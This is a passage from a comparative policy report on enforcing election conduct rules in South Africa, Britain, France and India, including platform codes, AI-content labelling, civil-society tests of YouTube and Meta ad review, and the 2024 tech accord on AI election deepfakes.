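A second case from 2024 resembles the complaints in India about Narendra Modi's addresses to the nation. On 26 May, three days before the vote, President Cyril Ramaphosa gave a televised speech on what the country had achieved over five years. The DA asked for a R200,000 fine and a 1% cut in the ANC's vote, but dropped the second request at the hearing. In *Democratic Alliance v Ramaphosa and Others* (2024), the Electoral Court accepted that the code can restrict how a president uses public office. It dismissed the case because it found that an ordinary viewer would have heard a head of state encouraging people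 to vote. Ramaphosa had spoken of what "we" had done and had not mentioned the ANC or its manifesto.

One can disagree with that reading, since the achievements of a government are also the ruling party's campaign material. But the court gave a public answer with reasons on a complaint against the most powerful politician in the country, which the Election Commission of India has often failed to do. It gave the answer almost five months late. None of these four disputes ended before polling day:

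| Dispute | Vote | Final ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA's text message about Zuma | 7 May 2014 | 19 January 2015 | No breach |
| DA's claim to have fired De Lille | 8 May 2019 | 23 July 2021 | IEC's order void |
| Threats by Reddy and Khanyile | 29 May 2024 | 3 July 2024 | Suspended fines |
| Ramaphosa's address | 29 May 2024 | 21 October 2024 | Dismissed |

The Electoral Court does impose fines that people have to pay, but a recent example came under a different law. In 2026 it fined GOOD R50,000 for hiding a R900,000 donation in the 2021 municipal elections, according to Briefly's *GOOD Party Fined R50,000 After Court Finds R900,000 Donation Was Deliberately Hidden*. Fines on the party's secretary-general and a company brought the total to R90,000. A hidden donation is easier to judge than the meaning of a speech because it leaves invoices. Polity's *GOOD Party appeals R90 000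 Electoral Court fine over funding violations* (2026) reports that GOOD has appealed.

### Broadcasters and platforms in South Africa

South African broadcasters must follow separate election rules as well as the terms of their licences. Stations may carry political advertisements only in an election period, and a station that accepts one party's advertisement must offer the others the same opportunity. An early set of government regulations stopped party election broadcasts 48 hours before polling began.

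Platforms have no comparable licence, so the IEC has relied on agreements. In October 2021, before municipal elections, it reached one with Google, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, according to the Electoral Commission (2021). For the 2024 national election it signed a Framework of Cooperation with Google, Meta, TikTok and the non-profit Media Monitoring Africa. SAnews' *IEC partners with social media giants* (2023) reports that the IEC had worked with platforms before, but that this was the first signed framework. The signatories did not include Twitter, which became X in July 2023, or any company whose main business is AI.

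The companies promised to deal quickly with complaints from the IEC or Media Monitoring Africa, a non-profit. Anyone can report suspected disinformation on the Real411 website. DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa’s 2024 elections* (2024) explains that Media Monitoring Africa's reviewers vetted these complaints and passed them on to the IEC. In BusinessLive's *Welcome to South Africa’s first AI election* (2024), the non-profit's director, William Bird, said of the balance between the signatories, "They have all the power". South African courts could fine and disqualify the people who spoke, but the platforms had only made a promise.

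The IEC has since tightened the rules for parties. On 4 September 2026, before the November municipal elections, it issued a Disinformation Code that carries the same sanctions as the main code. Parties and candidates must label AI-generated content before distributing it, avoid fake accounts and bot networks, and correct false information within 36 hours of learning of it (Electoral Commission, 2026). They also have 36 hours to report disinformation to Real411. The June draft, the Electoral Commission's *Electoral Code of Conduct on Countering Disinformation in the Local Government Elections* (2026), had allowed 24 hours for corrections and 72 for reports.

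This code also leaves out platforms and AI providers. The IEC signed a new partnership for them in October. SAnews' *IEC enters into partnership to counter disinformation* (2026) lists Google, Meta, TikTok and, for the first time, Microsoft as partners, but again not X. ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026), published the day after the vote, reported that 20 of 34 Real411 complaints (58.8%) were about posts on X, compared with eight for TikTok and three each for Facebook and WhatsApp.

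Those 34 complaints are too few to measure how much false content each platform carried. They probably cover only the last days, since George Herald's *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints, enlists Google, Meta and TikTok* (2026) had put the count above 700 two weeks earlier. Still, the largest group of the 34 concerned the one platform that had made no commitments. SAnews' *LGE 2026* (2026) reports that Real411's committee can refer a case to the IEC, the police or the Electoral Court. The committee can only recommend a remedy to a platform, according to Polity's *The Electoral Code of Conduct on Countering Disinformation* (2026).

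### Ofcom's election rules

Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, has an ordinary code that requires due impartiality on major political matters all year, and its *Section six* (2024) adds duties for the election period. For a general election, that period runs from the dissolution of Parliament to the close of the poll. In 2024 it lasted five weeks. The section covers Ofcom's licensees and the BBC, but not newspapers or social media.

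Broadcasters must give "due weight" to parties and independent candidates, based on evidence of their past and current support. If a candidate takes part in an item about their own constituency, the broadcaster must offer a place to every rival with significant support, but the item can go ahead if a rival refuses. A constituency report must also list all the candidates. No candidate may present a programme of any kind. Ofcom reminded stations of this rule before a round of local elections, according to Wiggin's *Ofcom publishes Note to broadcasters on politicians acting as presenters*. Candidates may appear in non-political programmes if the broadcaster planned the appearance before the election period began.

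On polling day in Britain, broadcasters must stop discussing and analysing election issues when the polls open at 7 a.m., and they may not publish any opinion poll until voting ends at 10 p.m. They can report that polling is under way and film party leaders going to vote. The Independent explains that campaigning continues, but speeches and interviews stay off television and radio. British law backs part of this by making it a criminal offence for anyone to publish exit polls before voting ends. *Why radio and TV can't talk about politics on polling day*, on the trade site media.info, puts the personal penalty at up to £5,000 or six months in prison.

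Ofcom's *Guidance Notes* leave compliance decisions to the broadcaster, and Ofcom does not approve programmes in advance. In India, by contrast, officials must certify a political advertisement before it airs. British stations need such a check less because the law bars paid political advertising from television and radio. When a station breaks the rules, Ofcom can make it broadcast a correction or a statement of Ofcom's findings. It can also fine a licensee up to £250,000 or 5% of its qualifying revenue, whichever is greater, and shorten or revoke the licence. It cannot take a licence from the BBC, which operates under a royal charter.

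Ofcom rarely uses the top of that range. In March 2008 James Whale, a presenter on the radio station TalkSport, urged listeners to vote for Boris Johnson as mayor of London. The station dismissed him, and Ofcom fined it £20,000 under its impartiality rules, months after Johnson had taken office. The rules also apply to American channels that hold a British licence, as Fox News did in 2016. Goldberg (2016) reports in *Section Six of Ofcom Broadcast Code engaged during UK Referendum about EU* that a programme Fox News showed on the day of the EU referendum drew a complaint under the polling-day rule.

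Ofcom can also rule quickly. On 28 November 2019, two weeks before a general election, Channel 4 held a climate debate between party leaders. Johnson, by then Prime Minister, did not attend, and the channel put a melting ice sculpture in his place. The Conservatives complained of bias. Ofcom's election committee rejected the complaint on 3 December, nine days before the vote, finding that the sculpture did not represent Johnson personally and that the programme had reflected Conservative views. During the same row, a Conservative source told BuzzFeed News that the party might review the channel's remit if it won. Licences give a regulator power over broadcasters, but politicians can be tempted to use that power too.

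### France's silence and the Macron leak

In France, campaigning stops at midnight at the start of the day before the vote. From then until the polls close, article L49 of the electoral code forbids anyone to distribute leaflets or to send the public election propaganda by any electronic means, including websites and social media. The fine is €3,750. Separate provisions, with fines of up to €75,000, ban publishing opinion polls over the same weekend and releasing early results. Article L48-2 forbids candidates to raise a new controversy so late that their opponents cannot usefully respond.

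The hardest test of these rules came in the second round of France's 2017 presidential election, held on Sunday 7 May between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen. On the Friday evening, an anonymous user posted about nine gigabytes of emails and documents stolen from Macron's campaign. WikiLeaks and far-right American accounts soon spread the links on Twitter. Minutes before midnight, Macron's campaign announced that it had been hacked and said the files mixed genuine documents with forgeries. The silence period began at midnight, and neither candidate could campaign on the subject after that.

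On Saturday the national commission that supervises presidential campaigns asked the media not to report the contents of the leaked documents, warning that republishing stolen data, probably mixed with false information, could be a crime. French newsrooms largely complied. *Le Monde* told readers that it had seen some of the documents but would not publish them before the vote, because there were too many to check in time and because whoever released them meant to disrupt the election. It said it would report anything important later, after proper investigation.

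The silence rule restrained television, radio and the established press, which kept out most of the explanation that would have given a mass of dull emails political meaning. It also kept Le Pen's campaign from using the leak for the last day and a half. But the files stayed online, where anyone in France could open them, and foreign accounts kept posting. The rule also bound Macron's campaign, which would have lost its chance to reply if it had been an hour slower.

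The evidence does not show that the election silence secured Macron's victory with 66% of the vote. He was far ahead in the polls before the leak, the leaked files contained no great scandal, and reporters could hardly have read nine gigabytes in a weekend whatever the law. His campaign had also spoken publicly about hacking attempts for months, so its announcement about the leak was easy to believe. Voters would not have needed journalists to explain a short forged recording released at the same hour in a closer race.

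France could do little to enforce its law against the people responsible. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the operation, and the French government publicly blamed the same service in April 2025, eight years after the vote. The rule had already proved hard to enforce at home. In 2012, Twitter users got around the ban on early results by sharing leaked estimates in code under the hashtag #RadioLondres, a reference to wartime broadcasts from London to occupied France.

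### What the better-enforced rules have in common

Compliance was best among British broadcasters and French newsrooms. Ofcom knows who its licensees are and deals with them between elections, so a station that broke the polling-day rule would still have to answer to a regulator that can revoke its licence. French newspapers need no licence, but they have known editors, an address in France and a reputation with readers. The commission could reach them all with one statement on a Saturday, but it had no such way to reach anonymous accounts abroad.

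The threat of losing a candidacy should work in the same way, because a candidacy is what a politician most wants to keep, but South Africa's experience is a warning about relying on it. Courts hesitate to take a candidate away from voters, just as the Indian authority has avoided withdrawing a party's recognition, and the severity of the penalties led South Africa's Constitutional Court to narrow the rule. Ofcom fined TalkSport £20,000, far less than it could have, but the station had to pay. A moderate penalty probably deters more than a drastic one if the enforcer is willing to use only the moderate one.

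Speed depends on more than having a special court. South Africa has one, but the High Court gave the fastest decision in the text-message case. Outcomes were delayed by appeals or by an authority that took weeks to file. Ofcom's committee resolved the ice sculpture complaint in five days because it could decide the matter itself. The best design would combine a quick first ruling that takes effect immediately with a later appeal. South Africa had such first rulings in 2019 until the courts held that the IEC lacked the power to make them.

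The rules also differ in how easy they are to check. A regulator can easily tell whether a station discussed the election after seven in the morning. But South African judges took months to decide whether a message was false, or whether a president's speech was really campaigning, and they disagreed. Ofcom's due-weight rule is nearly as vague as the South African rules, but it works tolerably well because broadcasters can learn from years of published decisions and expect to deal with the regulator again.

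## What happened when India extended its code to platforms and AI?

When the Election Commission of India (ECI) extended its election rules to social media companies in 2019, it asked the companies to write the rules themselves. Unlike Ofcom with broadcasters, it had no history of regulating them. On 19 March, nine days after announcing that year's national election, it met their trade body, the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), and companies including Facebook, WhatsApp, Twitter, Google, ShareChat and TikTok. It urged them to produce a document "on the lines of the model code of conduct", according to NDTV's *Facebook, Twitter, TikTok to Develop 'Code of Ethics' to Prevent Misuse*. They agreed to have one ready by the next day.

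### The code that the platforms wrote

The companies presented their Voluntary Code of Ethics on 20 March 2019, and it took effect immediately (The Hindu, 2019). They promised to run voter education campaigns, open a priority channel for the ECI with dedicated staff, and make paid political advertising more transparent, for instance with their existing labels.

Most of the promises were qualified. The companies would "endeavour" to help users find election information, "where appropriate and keeping in mind the principle of freedom of expression". The one firm deadline concerned section 126, the law behind the 48-hour silence period. If the ECI reported a breach of that section, its order would be "acknowledged and/or processed within three hours". Read literally, this wording allowed a company to meet the deadline by confirming receipt of the order. For all other breaches, the companies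 promised to act "expeditiously".

The ECI described the code's advertising commitments as stronger than they were. Its *"Voluntary Code of Ethics" by Social Media Platforms* (2019) listed a commitment to ensure that officials had certified every political advertisement in advance, as they must for television. The code's text, which *Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) developed a "Voluntary Code of Ethics"* (2019) reproduces, commits the companies only to give advertisers a way to submit a certificate and to act on uncertified advertisements that the ECI reported to them. The ECI therefore had to find uncertified advertisements online before the companies were expected to act, whereas television channels may not air them at all.

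The code had no penalty, and outsiders could not check whether the companies followed it. The companies had to report to the ECI on their work only if it asked, and the request had to go through IAMAI. Sunil Arora, then Chief Election Commissioner, welcomed the code but called it "a work in making", according to Manupatra (2019).

The ECI's only evidence that the code had worked was its September 2019 announcement that platforms had acted on 909 cases it had reported during the national election. It did not publish how many cases it had reported in total, how quickly the companies acted, or whether they removed the content.

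The ECI nevertheless extended the code to the state elections then under way in Haryana and Maharashtra, and to all future elections. The code still applied five years later. *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), a set of training slides from the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, listed X, Google, Facebook, WhatsApp, ShareChat and the Indian network Koo as signatories. None was primarily an AI company.

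### What Facebook wanted from the code

In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen made public a large set of Facebook's internal documents. Based on these documents, *Facebook convinced poll panel to settle on a voluntary code* (Ananth and Bhardwaj, 2021) reported that the ECI had originally intended to regulate social media strictly, but Facebook persuaded it to accept a voluntary code. Facebook did much of the persuading through IAMAI, which negotiated for the whole industry.

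The Intersection's *How Facebook jumped without a hoop*, the longer version of their story, describes what the company was trying to avoid. In July 2018 the ECI had set up a committee under Umesh Sinha, one of its deputy commissioners. In a draft report in January 2019, the committee proposed that the ECI direct platforms to keep political advertisements off their services during the silence period. According to people involved, Facebook pushed back hard. Facebook also wanted platforms to have up to 72 hours to remove flagged content, while the ECI held out for three hours.

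Ten days after voting ended, Facebook's civic integrity team sent colleagues a memo about the election. One listed goal had been to prevent "any bad regulation or law for social media on election integrity". The team wrote that the code had let Facebook's apps carry on "without attracting any new election law" and had helped the company avoid an "onerous and prescriptive direction" from the Bombay High Court, which was hearing a case about campaign silence on social media.

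Employees who report to their own company have a reason to exaggerate their success, and the ECI disputed the story. Its spokesperson correctly said that section 126 already banned political advertising on social media during the silence period, and that the platforms had promised to act on breaches. But this does not answer the main point. The committee's proposal would have required platforms to keep the advertisements off their services, while the code let them wait until the ECI reported one.

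An ECI official gave a more practical reason, saying Parliament could not have amended the election law in time. A former official added that the ECI had no mandate to make law itself. The committee had recommended changing the government's draft internet rules, but it had also proposed directions, which need no new law. On 23 March 2019 the ECI did tell platforms and broadcasters to carry nothing in the silence period that could favour a party or candidate. But the code still left the ECI to find and report breaches.

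Facebook later showed that it could have paused advertisements when it blocked new political ones for seven days before the 2020 presidential election in the United States, which has no legal silence period.

### Two tests of the advertising checks in 2024

By the 2024 election, AI tools could produce a convincing image in seconds, while the ECI still relied on finding and reporting bad content itself. The platforms' own checks therefore mattered a great deal, and advocacy groups tested them twice.

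In February and March 2024, before voting began, the digital rights group Access Now and Global Witness, which investigates corporate abuses, submitted false election advertisements to YouTube. Their report, *Votes will not be counted* (2024), explains that they wrote sixteen short messages in English and translated each into Hindi and Telugu. They turned the 48 texts into plain videos with black lettering on a coloured background, so the test concerned YouTube's review of false claims, not its ability to spot deepfakes. One message told women they could vote by text message. Others claimed that the voting age had risen to 21 or that the ECI had disqualified the largest opposition parties.

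YouTube approved all 48. The groups had scheduled the advertisements for a distant date and withdrew them after approval, so nobody saw them.

Google replied that the advertisements had passed only an initial check and that the groups had deleted them before its other reviews. In ThePrint's *YouTube okayed ads with polls disinfo, report finds* (2024), a Google spokesperson added that its systems would have blocked or removed any that broke its policies. Access Now's Shruti Narayan answered that Google did not deny having cleared every advertisement in a review. Both statements may be correct. The groups could not ethically let the advertisements run, so they could not learn what Google's later checks would have caught. But an advertiser with bad intentions would not have withdrawn them, and false voting instructions can do harm in the few hours before a later check.

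YouTube did better in similar tests in other countries. Before the 2022 midterm elections in the United States, it rejected every false advertisement that Global Witness submitted in English and Spanish, and banned the group's channel. In a test in Britain later in 2024, YouTube and TikTok rejected all the advertisements or suspended the accounts, according to Global Witness. Language alone can't explain the difference, because a third of the Indian advertisements were in English. More than half of the messages had content specific to India, which may have made them harder to catch, but the one about voting by text message closely matched an example of banned content in YouTube's policy. Google did not answer when TIME asked how many of its advertisement reviewers spoke English, Hindi and Telugu.

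The second test concerned Meta. Ekō's *As India election underway, Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated ads* (2024) reports on an experiment that the corporate accountability group ran with India Civil Watch International between 8 and 13 May. The researchers submitted 22 advertisements in five languages from new Facebook accounts outside India. They targeted districts about to vote and scheduled the ads to run in the silence period. Each ad included an image from a widely used AI generator (Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E).

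Meta approved 14 of the 22 ads within a day. Some called for burning Muslims, one called for the execution of an opposition leader, and two claimed that people were destroying voting machines and urged an uprising. None of the images was labelled as AI-made, although Meta had promised before the election to detect and label such material. The researchers deleted all of the ads before publication.

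Meta rejected eight advertisements, five for hate speech or incitement and three because they might count as political advertisements, which only advertisers with a confirmed identity may run. The identity rule therefore blocked three advertisements that the content rules had missed. The researchers also found that they could get a rejected advertisement approved by changing a few words or generating a new image.

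These results show that someone outside India, with a new account and free time, could get calls for violence approved to run during the hours when Indian law forbids campaigning. They do not give a failure rate for Meta's checks, because the sample is small and the researchers wrote the advertisements to provoke and reworked some after a rejection. Meta told Storyboard18 that it could not comment on the claims because the researchers had deleted the advertisements.

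In a letter to Ekō, Meta also described how it handled the silence period. Advertisers were responsible for obeying the law, and Meta removed advertisements that the ECI reported through a priority channel. This is the same arrangement as in 2019, and it leaves the ECI to find advertisements that Meta may be showing only to users in one district. Real campaigns took advantage of this. A study by the Indian research group Lokniti-CSDS, which Ekō cites, found that the BJP ran most of the online advertisements during the silence period and that Congress also ran many. Meta's letter also cited the accord on election deepfakes that it and other technology companies had signed that February.

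### The direction of 6 May 2024

On 6 May, two days before the Meta test began, the ECI issued a press note, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), telling parties not to publish or circulate deepfakes or plainly false information. Parties had to remove such content within three hours of learning of it. They also had to warn the person responsible, report unlawful posts and fake accounts to the platforms, and take persistent problems to a government committee that hears appeals against platforms' decisions.

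Two of the seven phases of voting were over by then, and the Model Code of Conduct (MCC) had been in force for seven weeks. Most voters had yet to vote, so the direction could still have made a difference. But apart from the three-hour deadline, the ECI mainly reminded parties of existing law. A party can meet that deadline by deleting its own post, even if copies keep circulating in private chat groups. The press note does not mention a duty to publish a correction, which South Africa's election authority now requires of parties.

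The direction placed no duty on AI providers. Ekō's researchers easily produced pictures of a burning voting machine and of temples and mosques on fire, and the companies behind the image generators broke no ECI rule.

### Labels, records and a law for the whole year

On 16 January 2025, shortly before the Delhi state election, the ECI asked parties to label any image, video or recording that AI had generated or significantly altered. According to The Pioneer's *EC issues advisory on use of AI in poll campaigning* (2025), the label was to read "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". The ECI appears to have left the size and position of the label to the parties.

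The ECI closed that gap in October 2025, about two weeks before Bihar began voting. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) sets out the new requirements:

- The label must cover at least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio recording. In a video it must be at the top of the screen.
- The caption or metadata must name whoever generated the content.
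- Campaigns may not use a person's face, voice or identity without consent in a way that misleads voters.
- Parties must remove misleading AI content from their official channels within three hours of a report.
- They must keep internal records of all the AI material they produce, so that the ECI can check it.

The ECI based the advisory on Article 324 and applied it to every election until further notice. Anyone can check whether a label fills a tenth of the screen, but it is harder to tell whether an unlabelled video should have had one. The internal records that campaigns must keep could show this, but only if the ECI asks for them. The advisory also covers only parties, candidates and their campaign teams, so a supporter posting from an anonymous account does not have to label videos or keep records.

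In February 2026 the government extended the duties to platforms by amending the IT Rules, the regulations under India's main internet law. The changes took effect on 20 February and apply all year. Platforms must put permanent labels on synthetic content and are responsible if it appears without them (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*). They now have three hours, down from 36, to remove content when the authorities order it. An order can cover anything illegal under any Indian law.

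The rules also come closer than any ECI direction to imposing a duty on AI providers. A minister told Parliament in August that online services must use technical measures to stop users from creating unlawful synthetic content, as well as from sharing it, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The duty falls on "intermediaries", the legal term for services that carry other people's content. That term plainly covers a social network with a built-in image generator, but less obviously a company that offers only an image generator.

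| Date | Measure | Whom it binds | Removal deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Voluntary Code of Ethics | Platforms that signed | 3 hours to acknowledge or process silence-period breaches | Elections |
| May 2024 | ECI direction | Parties | 3 hours | 2024 campaign |
| January 2025 | ECI advisory | Parties | None reported | Campaigns |
| October 2025 | ECI advisory | Parties, candidates, campaign teams | 3 hours, on official channels | All elections until further notice |
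| February 2026 | IT Rules | Platforms and other intermediaries | 3 hours after an official order | All year |

Four of these measures include the three-hour limit, but it is much harder for platforms to meet than for parties. A party that learns of a deepfake on its own account knows where it came from and can delete it in a minute. A platform that receives an order must find the post, read it in whichever language it uses, and decide whether the order is lawful. The lawyer Akash Karmakar told Reuters that this was "practically impossible" within three hours, according to The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026). The government's published draft did not include the limit, and the technology news site MediaNama filed a freedom of information request to learn whether the government had consulted anyone. A platform that cannot check an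 order in time will usually find it safest to comply, which became important in Kerala a month later.

### What the figures from spring 2026 measure

The first big test of the new rules came in spring 2026, when Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry elected new legislatures. The Election Commission of India (ECI) announced the elections on 15 March, which brought the Model Code of Conduct (MCC) into force. On 19 April, the ECI reported that officials had since identified and acted on more than 11,000 posts and links.

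That total shows how active the officials were, not how many campaigns obeyed the rules, and it would rise if officials searched harder. The ECI counted breaches of the MCC together with "false narratives" about the voting process and posts that might disturb public order, and it gave no separate number for AI content. "Action" included removing a post and opening a police case, but also publishing a rebuttal, which leaves the post online. The ECI did not report how many posts came down within three hours, or which parties had posted them.

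Measuring compliance with the labelling rule would require sampling campaign posts, identifying those that contain AI material, and counting how many of them are labelled. The ECI's total instead includes only posts that officials had already singled out.

Using keyword searches, The Quint's fact-checkers found 19 AI-generated videos and images about the elections in four of the states, posted between January and April 2026. Neither the people who posted them nor the platforms had labelled any of them. Several came from official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), then the ruling party in Tamil Nadu.

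Nineteen is a small number, and the fact-checkers were looking for unlabelled material, so their finding can't be used to estimate how common it was. Some of it also predates the MCC. The most telling posts came from official accounts. Some attacked rivals, but others only presented a manifesto or celebrated a heritage listing, and labelling those would not have hurt the party. The owners of these accounts are known and had received the ECI's advisories, so if the rule does not work on them, it is unlikely to work on anyone who is harder to identify.

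Anonymous accounts reached far more people. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM (2026) summarizes a study of the Assam campaign by the Netherlands-based Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy. The foundation examined more than 2,400 posts on Facebook, Instagram and X from November 2025 to early April 2026, and judged at least 432 of them to be AI-made. Those posts drew over 45 million views, of which 40.2 million went to 102 pro-BJP posts from one Instagram account, Politooons. Many accounts in the network did not disclose an owner or any link to a party. Even if the parties had labelled all their own AI content, this would not have affected most of the AI-made content voters saw.

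The foundation also counted 119 breaches of the MCC, 15 of them linked to the personal account of the chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma. The Election Commission acted on none of them, according to Scroll's *Ahead of Assam polls, AI-generated disinformation targeted Muslims, state Congress chief*. The foundation is a campaigning organisation, and the count rests on its own reading of the MCC. Its monitoring also began four months before the MCC applied, so some of the posts may predate the code. Even so, its account is hard to reconcile with a total of 11,000 posts acted on, unless officials mostly acted on other kinds of posts.

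### Assam: a video six months too early

On 15 September 2025 the BJP's Assam branch posted a 31-second AI-generated video on X about an "Assam without BJP". It showed men in skullcaps and women in burqas filling the state's airport, tea estates and stadium, and men chopping beef by the roadside. The branch also used the video to link Gaurav Gogoi, the state leader of Congress, to Pakistan, warn that the population would become 90% Muslim, and tell viewers to choose their vote carefully. The video had nearly five million views when the fact-checking site Alt News wrote about it (republished in The Wire, 2025).

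The MCC forbids parties to aggravate differences between religious communities, and it is hard to think of a clearer example of such conduct. But the MCC did not take effect for Assam's state election until 15 March 2026, six months later. Congress still included a breach of the MCC among the charges in a police complaint it filed on 18 September, according to SabrangIndia's *Manufactured Realities*.

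Other rules did apply. Promoting enmity between religious groups is a crime in India at any time, and X's own policy bans repeated slurs against a protected group. Alt News journalists reported some of the account's posts to X and got no response. The police were in an awkward position because outside an election period they answer to the state government, which the BJP ran.

A journalist and a former High Court judge asked the Supreme Court to order the video's removal, and on 7 October it told X, the state and the central government to respond (Bar and Bench, 2025). The post was gone by 9 October, more than three weeks after it went up. On 29 April 2026, after Assam had voted, the same two judges closed a batch of older hate-speech petitions. They held that existing criminal law was sufficient and that courts could not create new offences. The video is not among the seven main cases in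 Bar and Bench's *From 'goli maro' speeches to 'corona jihad'*.

In February 2026 the same branch of the party also shared an AI video of Sarma shooting at framed photographs of men in skullcaps. Like the September video, it appeared before the MCC applied, and the party deleted it after a public outcry. A party loses little by starting such a campaign early, because reposted copies of a video are still circulating when the election period begins. Time limits on the use of government aircraft don't have this weakness, because a minister's flight in September does little for a campaign in March.

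### Kerala: removing a true story

In Kerala the MCC was in force, and the authorities acted within a day. The trouble there was their choice of target.

On 21 March 2026, Kerala's election office emailed parties a 2019 ECI letter about candidates with criminal records. The copy bore the seal of the BJP's state branch. After a rival party, the Communist Party of India (Marxist), published it on 23 March, the election office admitted the mistake and withdrew the document. According to Scroll's *Kerala Police orders social media platforms to remove posts carrying EC letter* (2026), the office said the BJP had sent in a photocopy with its own seal when asking about the rules, and staff had forwarded it without noticing the seal. The office suspended an official and called the episode a "purely clerical error".

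On 24 March the Kerala police ordered platforms to remove posts about the letter. South First's *Shooting the messenger* (2026) quotes a notice in which they wrote that one such post "blatantly insults the Election Commission of India" and could stir hostility between parties' supporters. The police warned that platforms that did not comply would be liable for abetment. The orders covered 270 accounts on X, 200 Facebook pages and 90 Instagram accounts, according to Udaya News' *EC circular row intensifies in Kerala as police crack down*. Journalists and opposition politicians were among those affected. Instagram blocked a post by the established news site Scroll, and X sent South First's editors a removal demand. Facebook and Instagram took down posts with the image, but several stayed up on X.

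In a statement quoted in Rediff's *'BJP seal' on affidavit* (2026), the police said that people were still circulating the image "in a misleading manner" after the election office had explained it, and they cited the MCC as a reason to act. A post that used the letter as proof that the BJP controlled the ECI, and left out the explanation, could mislead voters. But the letter was genuine, and the mistake had really happened. The election office could have corrected the false inference without hiding the facts by asking platforms to attach its explanation or by publishing it more widely.

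The orders also raise the question of a conflict of interest, because the posts concerned an error by the ECI's own staff and the state police report to the ECI while the MCC is in force. The cyber police told South First that they acted on the ECI's directions. Rathan Kelkar, the state's chief electoral officer, said he had not known of the notice but that the police had "the right to act". South First asked the police for the specific legal basis and got no answer. In 2024 the ECI took a month to respond to complaints about a speech by the Prime Minister.

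The February amendments made the problem worse by cutting the time platforms had to comply with removal orders from 36 hours to three. The police relied on provisions of the IT Act and the IT Rules that allow officials to have content removed, and platforms that refused risked prosecution. No court or other body outside the ECI's control had to approve the orders first.

Four days after the orders, Kelkar removed two more officials from election duty based on an inquiry into the letter, according to Onmanorama's *BJP seal row* (2026). The posts had drawn attention to a failure that the election office treated as serious. Any posts that the platforms removed are probably among the 11,000 on which the ECI reported action, since that total covers Kerala and includes "false narratives" about the election machinery.

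## What did AI companies promise for the 2024 elections, and did they show they kept it?

The accord that Meta cited in its reply to Ekō is *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024). Technology companies announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security officials. Unlike the code that platforms wrote for India in 2019, it had leading AI providers among its signatories and was meant for elections anywhere in the world.

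Twenty companies signed the accord at its launch, according to Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, which build general-purpose models; ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software; and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The platforms TikTok, Snap, LinkedIn and X also signed. Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr joined later, bringing the total on the Munich Security Conference's page to 27. Midjourney, one of the best-known image generators, did not sign.

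### What the signatories agreed to do

The accord covers "Deceptive AI Election Content", defined as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key people, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. A forged recording of a candidate withdrawing from the race would count. The definition leaves out text, so it would not cover a chatbot's written answer with the wrong polling date. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, objected to this gap soon after the launch because people had already used chatbots to spread election misinformation.

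The accord also exempts models meant for research or "primarily business-to-business" use. A provider that sells access mainly to other companies could therefore consider itself exempt, even if one of its customers makes campaign videos.

Within those limits, the companies committed to eight steps "through 2024". The wording determines how much each step requires.

| Step | What the companies promised | Wording that limits it |
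|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Support tools that identify AI images or certify a file's origin, and work toward machine-readable marks | "as appropriate" |
| 2. Risk assessment | Assess their models for the risk of deceptive election content | only "models in scope" |
| 3. Detection | Look for such content on their platforms | "seeking to detect", "might include" |
| 4. Response | Deal with the content they detect | "seeking to appropriately address", "may include" |
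| 5. Cooperation | Share best practices, and perhaps tools and technical signals | "exploring pathways" |
| 6. Transparency | Tell the public how they address such content | "for instance" |
| 7. Outside experts | Keep talking to civil society groups and academics | "established channels or events" |
| 8. Public awareness | Support education campaigns and tools that give users context | "supporting efforts" |

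The fourth step matters most to a candidate targeted by a deepfake, and it is among the weakest. A platform that finds the clip may label it, remove it or do something else it considers appropriate. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, pointed out that the companies had not committed to ban or remove deepfakes. The promise also covers only content the platform detects, so a company that searches less has less to act on.

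The accord's seven goals go further than its eight steps. The goals include "swift and proportionate responses" to incidents and a joint evaluation of how well the companies' handling of deceptive content worked, but none of the steps commits the companies to that evaluation.

Compared with the conduct codes in earlier sections, the accord is weakest on enforcement. It names the signatories, the conduct and an end date, but has no monitor, measure of success or penalty. Companies act "in line with their own policies and practices", so each one largely decides what compliance means. The accord's period is also odd because it follows the calendar rather than any country's campaign. Bangladesh, Taiwan, Pakistan and Indonesia had voted before the launch, and the steps ended on 31 December even if a campaign was still under way.

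### The case for a voluntary accord

Speed was a strong argument for the accord. In January 2024, robocalls with a cloned voice of President Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Congress had passed no law on AI in politics, but the companies had a text ready within weeks. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said it would help "manage this new reality" until the end of the year, but did not claim it would solve the problem, according to GZERO Media's *Tech accord on AI & elections will help manage the ‘new reality’* (2024).

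The accord could also cover elections in countries whose authorities cannot compel the companies. It gave voice-cloning companies, social networks and security firms a shared definition of the material they were meant to stop. It also called for platforms to protect satire, documentary work and political expression, which many hastily written laws neglect.

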